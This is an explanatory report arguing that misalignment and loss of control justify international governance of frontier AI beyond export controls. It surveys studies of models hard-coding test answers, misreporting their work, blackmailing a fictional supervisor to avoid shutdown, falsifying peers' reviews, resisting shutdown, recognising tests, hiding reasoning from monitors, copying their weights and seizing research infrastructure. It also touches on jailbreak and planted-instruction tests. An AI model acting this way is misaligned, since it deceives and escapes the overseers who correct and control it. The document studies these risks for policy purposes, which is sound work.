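# Misalignment and loss of control as reasons for governing the global spread of frontier AI

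## The argument in five steps

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The leading developers (a term that here includes companies, institutes and state bodies) are in the United States and China. The United States has tried to limit the spread of the ability to build such systems through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreign destinations or persons. Some researchers hold that these controls can be only part of the answer, because some of the danger comes from systems that their own developers fail to control. Their argument has five steps.

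1. The training methods in general use can produce misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developer did not intend.
2. Tests cannot yet rule this out.
3. A capable enough system could escape human control and do harm beyond the country that built it.
4. The ability to build such systems spreads.
5. Export controls decide who gets chips or models. They do not decide how carefully anyone builds.

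Export controls are therefore a partial answer.

Each claim rules out a simpler solution. If training reliably produced the intended goals, there would be nothing to govern. If tests were good enough, a developer could find and repair the fault before release. If harm stayed within a country's borders, its own regulators could handle it, and if only one country could ever build frontier AI, that country's law would be enough. Writers differ in which steps they emphasize. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, bases its case for international rules partly on the third step, that harms from AI cross jurisdictions. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is motivated mainly by misalignment. Chatham House's *AI export controls are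 not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the fourth step alone, arguing that chip controls by themselves will not stop China from developing advanced AI, which a reader can accept without worrying about misalignment.

The five claims and the conclusion are worded weakly (can, cannot yet, could), so accepting them does not require believing that disaster is likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the researcher Rose Hadshar's 2023 judgment that it is hard to be very confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. That uncertainty is enough to begin the argument, but it does not settle how much weight the conclusion should carry.

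### The basic terms

A developer who wants a coding assistant to write working software might reward it in training each time its program passes a set of automatic checks. The reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and Rendall and colleagues write that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain their rewards. The assistant may learn to rewrite the checks so that a broken program passes, which would be a small example of misalignment.

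Suppose the assistant then falsely reports that it has repaired the program, and the report earns it the reward. The system is now also engaging in deception, which means causing people to hold false beliefs about its behaviour or goals in a way that serves those goals. Suppose it also leaves the checks alone whenever the task looks like a test set by safety staff. That would be evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that someone is testing it, which can change how it behaves. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models can now often detect tests, which has made test results less trustworthy.

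The developer can still notice the trick, retrain the assistant or switch it off, so this is not yet loss of control. Loss of control begins when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system, or can do so only at extreme cost. This would be the case if the assistant had copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, so that switching off the developer's own machines no longer stopped it. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking, distinguishes loss of control from single unsanctioned acts in controlled experiments. It adds that a system needs both the capabilities to take control and the propensity to use them that way.

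Misalignment and loss of control can also occur separately. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) tabulates the possible combinations, including a system that nobody can control but that still enhances human welfare. The dangerous combination is a system that is both misaligned and uncontrolled. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people may lose control in many ways that involve no misalignment. The five-step argument concerns cases where both occur.

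The remaining terms describe what it takes to build and run these systems. Compute is computing power, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training a large model now takes about 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can copy and run it. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Distillation is training a model on another model's outputs, which lets a developer acquire some of the other model's abilities without its weights. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than a download.

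### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a gang has a model write code to shut down a hospital's network and the model works as asked. In a case of misalignment, the system itself causes harm that nobody asked for, even if its developer has decent motives and its customers obey the law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability.

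The difference matters because safeguards against misuse mostly screen people. An official deciding on a shipment of chips wants to know who the buyer is, what the buyer plans to do with them, and whether they will be passed on to someone worse. Those questions are sensible when the danger lies in the buyer's intentions, but they have no bearing on whether a system learns the goals its developer intended. A buyer who passes every check may still train a system that escapes control. Securing model weights against thieves has the same limit, because it doesn't protect against the model itself. Training a model to refuse requests from would-be bioterrorists is a different kind of safeguard, but it depends on the training having worked, which is in doubt when a model is misaligned.

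Still, the two purposes overlap. Denying chips to a reckless developer removes one place where a misaligned system could arise, whatever the official intended. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) records this as one of the arguments for strict control, since every further power that joins the frontier makes the competition harder to manage and leaves all of them less room for testing. Some of the tools also serve both purposes. A government that knows where its chips are can catch smugglers and find out what those chips are training, which is why Barnett treats chip monitoring as the groundwork for almost any attempt to slow or steer AI development.

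Misuse could also lead to loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which one person deliberately releases a capable AI agent with the instruction to survive and spread. Arresting that person would not bring the agent back under control.

So the claim is only that a control designed against misuse does not necessarily work against misalignment. When an export control helps, it does so by reducing the number of developers who could lose control of an AI system. It doesn't change the risk from developers who keep their access unless it changes how they behave.

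### Two readings of "wherever it is built"

In short, the argument is that misaligned AI is dangerous wherever it is built. This could mean that the risk *can arise* in any country, because developers everywhere use much the same training methods, or that it is *equally large* in every country, which is a far stronger claim and very likely false. Developers differ in how much care they take. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable people at most intellectual tasks) in 37 countries, and several of the programmes were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Developers also differ in how much compute they have, and a university group with a few dozen chips has too little to build a very powerful AI and lose control of it.

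The argument needs only the first reading. A little arithmetic shows why. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on stand for the probability that each developer loses control of a dangerous system over some period, and treat these events as independent. The probability that at least one developer does so is then

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A perfectly effective export control would remove the excluded developers' factors and leave the others unchanged. In an invented example, if two permitted developers each run a 2% risk and one excluded developer runs a 10% risk, the control reduces the total from about 13.6% to 4%. If all three run a 5% risk, the total falls from about 14.3% to 9.8%. The argument claims only that some risk remains, which is true in both cases, but the remaining risk is under a third of the original in the first case and over two thirds in the second.

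An official who believes that American developers are much more careful than Chinese ones has a reason to think that export controls could remove most of the risk, but has not refuted the argument. Refuting it would require showing that the risk from the permitted developers themselves is close to zero, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who do not oppose chip controls, say today's safeguards offer only limited reliability.

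An obvious weakness of the sum is that it holds the *p*'s fixed. A developer with a comfortable lead (the time by which it is ahead of the next developer in capability) might use some of it to be more careful, while a rival that fears falling behind might cut corners. Either effect could outweigh the subtraction, and much of the dispute over export controls is about which effect is larger.

### How loss of control entered official language

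Researchers made the first step of the argument before governments took notice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, traces one influential version to Ajeya Cotra, who argued in 2022 that, without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably lead to loss of control.

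A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 brought extreme risk from AI to wide public attention. Its main clause is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the rest places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors from Chinese universities. Writers on alignment often cite the statement, but it doesn't mention misalignment or control. It specifies no cause of extinction, so it could equally apply to extinction caused by terrorists using AI. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went a little further in the press release. He distinguished immediate problems such as malicious use from the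 possibility that future AI systems might threaten human existence, and called for global action on the latter.

Control appeared in American federal policy that October, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. *EO 14110* (2024), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives three examples of such tasks: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is close to the language of misalignment, but the drafters left open who does the evading. The wording covers both a system that hides its behaviour from its developer and one that helps a person hide from the authorities.

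The duties in the order divide more clearly into those concerned with AI systems, whoever owns them, and those concerned with foreign customers. Domestic companies training models above 10²⁶ operations had to report their safety test results to the government, including results on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Biden also committed the government to promoting safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

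A few days later, in November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Their declaration, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, named issues of control among the particular risks of frontier AI, alongside misuse and cybersecurity. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominate members to the report's advisory panel.

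President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out later that year. Hendrycks wrote the new paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, for people who think about national security. It sets out three threats: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that slip from human control. A full section covers the third threat and describes three ways it could happen. Societies may hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. Someone may release a dangerous agent on purpose. Or a developer may start what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, a form of recursive self-improvement in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Hendrycks and his co-authors give the example of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace and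 is copied 10,000 times. They consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start such a process at full speed with today's safeguards.

Hendrycks and colleagues also state the cross-border step more flatly than any of the earlier documents. They write that if one state loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority, "it jeopardizes the security of all states". But their proposals on chips aim to keep them from rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, which addresses misuse. They rely mainly on deterrence between states to address the danger that a great power loses control of its own system.

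The vocabulary has not settled since. When Apollo Research introduced its own classification of loss of control in *Technical AI Governance* in November 2025, it complained that policymakers still had no uniform definition. In Washington the emphasis has moved towards cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409 of 2026, the successor to Biden's order in this field, provides for voluntary oversight of advanced models but not licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's approach as treating such models as potential dual-use tools, which are dangerous in the wrong hands. Export controls were designed for that kind of danger.

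## Why any developer's system can turn out misaligned, and why tests can miss it

An AI system's goals come from its training, and developers in the United States and China train their systems in much the same way.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjusts its weights so that it predicts the next word (or fragment of a word) more accurately. A model that does this well has learned facts, programming languages and styles of argument. It has also learned a good deal about how people flatter, cheat and make excuses, because the text is full of examples.

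The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the predictor to carry out tasks. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people who rate answers, from a second model that imitates those ratings, or from an automatic check. Programming suits automatic checks especially well, because a computer can run a set of tests millions of times at little cost. The algorithm uses only the score, so the developer's aim affects the weights only as far as the score captures it.

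Here is how the coding assistant from the previous section could come to fake its results. Suppose the developer sets it hard programming problems and gives a reward of 1 when its program passes the automatic tests and 0 when it fails. The assistant can try to solve the problem, which works 5% of the time. It can also write a program that recognises the inputs in the tests and returns the expected answers, which passes 90% of the time and is useless for anything else. Early in training the assistant almost never does this, say once in a hundred attempts. (All these numbers are invented.) In a simplified version of the learning rule, the odds of the shortcut after *t* rounds of training are

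odds(*t*) = odds(0) × e^(η(*r*ₛ − *r*ₕ)*t*)

where *r*ₛ is the average reward for the shortcut, *r*ₕ is the average reward for an honest attempt, and η sets the size of each step. With η = 1 the odds more than double every round. The shortcut goes from 1% of attempts to about 41% after five rounds and 98% after ten.

The developer wanted working software, but the reward formula did not include that goal. Nobody had to be malicious for this to happen, and the reward was a reasonable attempt to measure the right thing.

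A careful developer can reduce the problem by reviewing the programs and giving no reward to any shortcut the reviewers catch. If they catch a share *c* of the shortcuts, the average reward for a shortcut drops to 0.90(1 − *c*), and training stops favouring it only once *c* exceeds about 94%. Below that, the assistant still learns to cheat, but more slowly. Reviewers also catch crude shortcuts more easily than subtle ones, so a partial review shifts the rewards towards cheating that looks like honest work. This is one way training against misbehaviour can produce deception.

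Behaviour like that in the example occurs in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives them cybersecurity exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules of the task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to break the rules without being prompted to. It also mentions earlier reports of models that hard-coded the answers to programming tasks, which is the shortcut in the example. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. UK AISI infers that the rate of cheating depends substantially on the developer's training techniques.

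A developer could tolerate a model that cheated only on exercises, but researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory in China found that narrow faults can spread. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) retrained four open-weight models on examples that contained mistakes in mathematics, code or medicine. The models came from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in China and from Google in the United States. The researchers then tested whether each model, under pressure, would contradict its own answers to neutral questions. All four became more dishonest on subjects unrelated to the flawed examples. Subtle mistakes often increased dishonesty as much as glaring ones did, and in a few cases more.

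Liu and colleagues also diluted the flawed medical examples with clean data. Dishonesty fell as the share of flawed data shrank, but even at 1%, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored roughly 30% and ByteDance's Seed roughly 24% on a measure of how far dishonesty had risen above the original model's. In another experiment, closer to what companies do every day, the researchers trained models on conversations that users with biased preferences had liked, and the models again became less honest. These were mid-sized models altered on purpose, and dishonest answers are a long way from a plan to escape. But small flaws in data or feedback, which every developer has, can also change a frontier model's behaviour in areas far removed from the flaws.

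None of these steps depends on the developer's nationality. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that it had trained its R1 model using reinforcement learning with automatic checks, including test cases for code. American developers rely on the same technique. Developers differ in their data, their scoring, how thoroughly they check for shortcuts, and how long they will delay a release to fix what they find. The same kinds of misbehaviour should therefore appear across developers, at different rates.

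### One scenario, several developers

The best-known comparison is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch and colleagues cast each model as an assistant with access to a fictional company's emails. From the emails, the model could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Anthropic had already seen its own Claude Opus 4 attempt it, and the study extended the test to 16 frontier models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new papers. In the version that drew the most attention, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, whose developer presents itself as the safety-minded one, blackmailed the supervisor in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1, the only Chinese model of the five, did so in 79%.

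*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 successor by Potter and colleagues, put more Chinese models through the same test as American ones. It examined whether a model would act to save another AI system from shutdown. The scenarios take place at a fictional AI company called OpenBrain, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). One worry behind the research was that an AI "manager" might inflate another agent's performance review if a poor one would get that agent switched off. The final version of the study covers five American models (GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three Chinese ones (Z.ai's GLM 4.7, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). All eight took some misaligned action to protect themselves or their peer, ranging from deliberate errors to interference with the shutdown, and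 rates reached 99% in some conditions. The models had no instructions to do any of this and only learned about their past dealings with the peer.

An independent team has since replicated the main findings for five of the models, including the Kimi and DeepSeek ones. Its *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* also found that the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as readily as an AI agent that might be shut down. The behaviour may therefore have little to do with solidarity among machines. It could be closer to a person's reluctance to get a colleague fired, which the models could have absorbed from human writing. False reports are a problem either way for a developer who relies on one AI system to supervise another, but the replication makes it harder to treat the result as an early sign of AI systems banding together against people.

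*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) looks at AI agents that overstep limits while trying to be useful. In its scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 family had failure rates above 85%. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 tended to work round a restriction in several steps, while DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller Qwen models went ahead despite it. DeepSeek-V3 thus behaved more like an American model than like R1, which comes from the same Chinese company. Models with more reasoning ability did not behave better overall. They showed less strategic deception than their standard versions, but much more direct misbehaviour, at around 80%.

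### Where developers differ

Although the rates are high in every column, the developer still matters, as tests of resistance to shutdown show. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate dropped to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when an instruction put shutdown above everything else. All three models come from American companies, so a comparison by country would miss this difference.

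The US government's comparisons of American and Chinese models measure resistance to hijacking and misuse rather than misalignment. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three DeepSeek models. It found that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. Under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests so that a model drops its refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A joint assessment by CAISI (2026) and UK AISI found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. An earlier CAISI report on Kimi K2 Thinking dealt mainly with the model's capability.

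The gap between 94% and 8% is enormous, but it concerns misuse. A model that obeys any stranger has weak defences against bad instructions, which is nearly the opposite of pursuing goals of its own. It would be fair to treat the results as indirect evidence about misalignment, since a company that spends little on making its models refuse criminals may also spend little on looking for misalignment. That inference is loose, though, and the CAISI tests did not measure whether DeepSeek's models are more or less misaligned than American ones.

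Where researchers have compared behaviour rather than safeguards, Chinese and Western models have similar averages. *Not a Monolith* (2026) had models play strategic games and recorded how often they settled into aggressive play. The average was 5.0% for both the four Chinese developers and the Western group. Rates ranged from 1% to 9% within the Chinese group, where DeepSeek and GLM tended to give way to aggression and Qwen and Kimi tended to resist it, and from 2% to 14% among the Western models. Aggression in a game isn't misalignment, and four developers make a small sample, but these results count against treating "Chinese models" as a single type.

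Chinese evaluators report the same unevenness. Liu and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025, first edition) sorted recent models into green, yellow and red zones and found none in the red. Most were in the green for deception and for self-replication, with certain reasoning models in the yellow. Summarizing earlier honesty tests, Liu and colleagues note that models of similar size and accuracy differed widely between families. They attribute this to architecture, pretraining data and alignment methods, all of which the developer chooses.

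### Deception and the model that recognises a test

When UK AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not consistently admit to having attempted it, and they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may reflect honest confusion, since models often acknowledged an action but called it permitted. An evaluator who has only the transcript often can't tell confusion from deception.

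A system can deceive its testers by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming so that it looks weaker than it is. Researchers can study this ability by telling a model to aim for a particular low score. In the experiments that Liu and colleagues summarise, the models that were best at following instructions and reasoning were also the most susceptible to such prompts. This shows that capable models can hide their abilities when told to, but not whether they would do so without being told.

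Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes a clean test result less informative. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. Her test catches a misaligned model 80% of the time and never flags an aligned one, so a clean result lowers her estimate to about 2%. Now suppose a misaligned model would recognise the test 60% of the time and behave well whenever it did. The test would then catch it only 32% of the time, and a clean result would lower her estimate only to about 7%.

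Models' ability to recognise tests seems to grow with ordinary training. In a joint study of September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The share rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning that was aimed at capability and not at spotting tests. These figures are a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The study also found evidence that this awareness changes behaviour, as models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested.

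More recent figures cover models from developers in both countries. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, adapted an Anthropic misalignment test and ran it on Chinese models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports evaluation awareness of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the announcement of a talk on the findings, gives 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though the model's reasoning showed that it had recognised a fictional scenario. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. The tests differ too much to rank the models, but they found evaluation awareness in models from all three developers.

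Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models could tell evaluation from deployment when asked to. One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, and UK AISI has built a tool for this that imitates real working conditions. Another is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If a model plans to cheat, the plan may appear there even when the answer looks innocent.

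That remedy has become less dependable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

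OpenAI notes that these findings rest largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade, so they show what Astra can do but are little evidence of what it tends to do. The company saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. In its other alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Monitors can also check a model's actions without reading its reasoning, and Forkast notes that Astra does better than Sol on that measure.

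OpenAI reported that its new model behaves better, but also that one of the main ways of checking a model's behavior now works less well. Six days after the release, the company revised the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to make clear that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Some tests for misalignment use scenarios that seldom occur in real companies, such as an AI system finding evidence of an affair in its inbox when it is about to be replaced. Critics say that researchers keep adjusting these scenarios until some model misbehaves and then announce that models misbehave. The people who run such tests concede much of this. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, reports that the first versions of its tests typically produced no unsanctioned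 behaviour and had to be modified to produce some. It also explains how such changes can mislead. Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which the model faces replacement, modifies it until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall simply because the version with the threat was selected for an unusually high rate, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the fall that the model was trying to preserve itself.

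To get round this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario, changing one feature at a time and measuring how behaviour shifted. They ran 23 models through 11 environments and collected over 600,000 samples. Six of the features were strategic, in that they ought to matter to a system that pursues goals, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between its goals and people's. Another six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, were not strategic. The strategic features should dominate if the misbehaviour were all scheming, but have no special importance if models were merely reacting to odd prompts. The two groups explained behaviour about equally well. More capable models were not more strategic overall, though there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to conflicts between goals.

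Thorstad takes the objection further, using the shutdown experiment. No model in it could have caused serious harm by continuing its mathematics. It was one study of one task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down, or why. Thorstad accepts that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. But he argues that this gives little support for the claim that they would resist when the result would be a catastrophe.

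There is also direct evidence of good behaviour. Souly and colleagues had four models act as research assistants at an AI company, where a misaligned system could sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases of sabotage. In later tests, which included Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI again found no sabotage that the models began on their own. Models did less well when the test started them partway through a sabotage attempt, and the Institute thinks those results deserve close attention.

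The evidence that models cheat does not depend on the blackmail scenario. Nobody designed UK AISI's cybersecurity exercises to tempt models into breaking rules, but every model in the analysis tried to break them. In one case, a configuration mistake had made a task impossible, and the model kept trying until it triggered a security alert at the Institute. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, described in the next section, did not come from invented scenarios either.

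Failures too rare to show up in testing can also be numerous once a model is widely used. If a model behaves well in each of 1,000 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 failures, though most would be trivial. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

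Thorstad's point about catastrophe still stands after these replies. The evidence supports the claim that current methods can produce misaligned behaviour in models from many developers, and that tests can't yet rule it out. It does not show how likely a more powerful system would be to fight for control. At this stage, the five-step argument requires only the claim about current methods and tests, but justifying drastic policy would take more than these experiments provide.

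### How much depends on the developer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that the danger is real but thinks it varies between developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the chance of disaster is therefore not fixed. Whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can examine the model's inner workings, and whether it will hold the model back, by choice or because the law requires it, when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, though never zero.

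This is compatible with the first step of the argument. If the outcome depends on careful training, then careless training can produce a misaligned system in any country, and Amodei worries about this happening in a world where a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI. He does deny that the risk is equally large everywhere. In terms of the previous section's formula, he says that the *p*'s differ a great deal and that a developer can push its own *p* close to zero.

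The behavioural evidence for his view is fairly good. UK AISI found that cheating varied with training techniques and did not track capability. GPT-5 obeyed a plain instruction to accept shutdown, while Grok 4 mostly didn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the sharpest change within one company. On a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI built that test and ran it on its own models, so it is not independent evidence. But such a large drop between successive models is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have no influence over this behaviour.

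Whether care can bring the risk *near zero* is much less clear. Amodei says he founded Anthropic to make the right choices, yet its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional supervisor as often as any of the five models. UK AISI points out that developers have known about cheating for more than a year and that training it away reliably may not be easy. The worked example suggests why, since the shortcut still earns more reward than honest work even when a careful reviewer catches 90% of shortcuts. Anthropic also benefits if people believe that careful developers can build powerful AI safely, which is a reason to ask for evidence but not to think Amodei wrong.

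A developer's country doesn't determine how careful the developer is, either. Z.ai, whose GLM 4.7 was among the models that protected their peers, has put its name to a risk framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has authors from Z.ai and from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. China also has an official framework, which a later section discusses. A published framework shows that a developer has thought about the risk, but it is little evidence of what happens in the developer's training runs. The same is true of American companies' safety documents.

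To act on Amodei's point and hold back only careless developers, a government or other overseer therefore has to find out which developers are careful. Documents aren't enough, and a clean test result is weaker evidence the better a model is at recognising tests. Two developers could show an inspector equally good scores even if one had trained its model not to cheat and the other had trained its model to cheat only where nobody is looking. To tell them apart, the inspector would need to see how each company trains its models.

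## How control could be lost, and how the harm would cross borders

According to Bengio and colleagues, control can be lost only if an AI system has abilities that could defeat human oversight, is disposed to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The evidence on misalignment mainly concerns the system's disposition.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, concentrate on the third because researchers still understand the other two poorly. They want developers and governments to look at where a system is used, what resources it can access and what it is allowed to do. A model that drafts emails but can't send them has few ways to cause harm, whatever its goals.

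Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research also plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by how much damage each would do and how hard the damage would be to stop. They call the mildest category "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to end. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on a similar division, between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. An emergency plan is useful only in the first kind of case, because nothing but prevention would help in the second.

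### Four ways to lose control

A misaligned system may well cause trouble first on its developer's own network, because the developer trains and tests it there, often without the safeguards of the released product. An AI agent that found a flaw in the restrictions on its computer could read files outside its task, take over accounts or alter the records its supervisors rely on. If it gained control of the monitoring software, it could hide its activity, and if it gained access to the training data, it could influence later models.

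To do this, the agent must be good at finding security flaws and persistent enough to work through many of them. Ordinary security practices can stop it, including separate networks, permissions no wider than the task requires, and people who act on alerts. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models had disabled oversight mechanisms only in simulated laboratory settings. By July, agents had taken over part of OpenAI's real research infrastructure, so current systems can manage the early steps. Hiding from a developer that is actively looking for them would be much harder.

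The situation is worse if copies of the system run on computers that the developer doesn't control. For that to happen, the system would have to copy its weights out, find computers that can run them, keep those computers running and replace copies as people deleted them. Bengio and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well on tests of obtaining compute but had uneven results on the other tasks, and that models could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks. In one laboratory study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to a new server when it had the chance.

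Those two models are old, and newer ones are far better at breaking into computers, so the results probably understate what is possible. Hardware is still an obstacle, because a model with a terabyte of weights needs a rack of expensive chips to run at a useful speed, and the owners of such chips have good reason to notice when someone else is using them. Tighter security around weights and customer checks by cloud companies would also help.

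A third possibility is that recursive self-improvement produces systems that nobody understands, because people approve changes they can no longer follow. A flaw in one model's goals could then pass to its successors without anyone recognising it. Such self-improvement requires systems that can carry out research projects lasting weeks with little help. Bengio and colleagues judged in February that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, though the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He describes recursive self-improvement as "starting to happen" across the industry. A developer can stop the process at any time by refusing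 to use a change until its staff understand it, but doing so would slow development.

People can also lose control of an AI system by coming to depend on it. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance its grid. The system does the job well for ten years, and the engineers who used to do it by hand retire. If the company then discovers that the system has been pursuing a goal of its own, it can't switch the system off without risking blackouts. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance *passive* loss of control and treat it separately from the active kind. It can happen even if the system never escapes and isn't especially good at deception or hacking, as long as it is useful enough that people stop maintaining an alternative.

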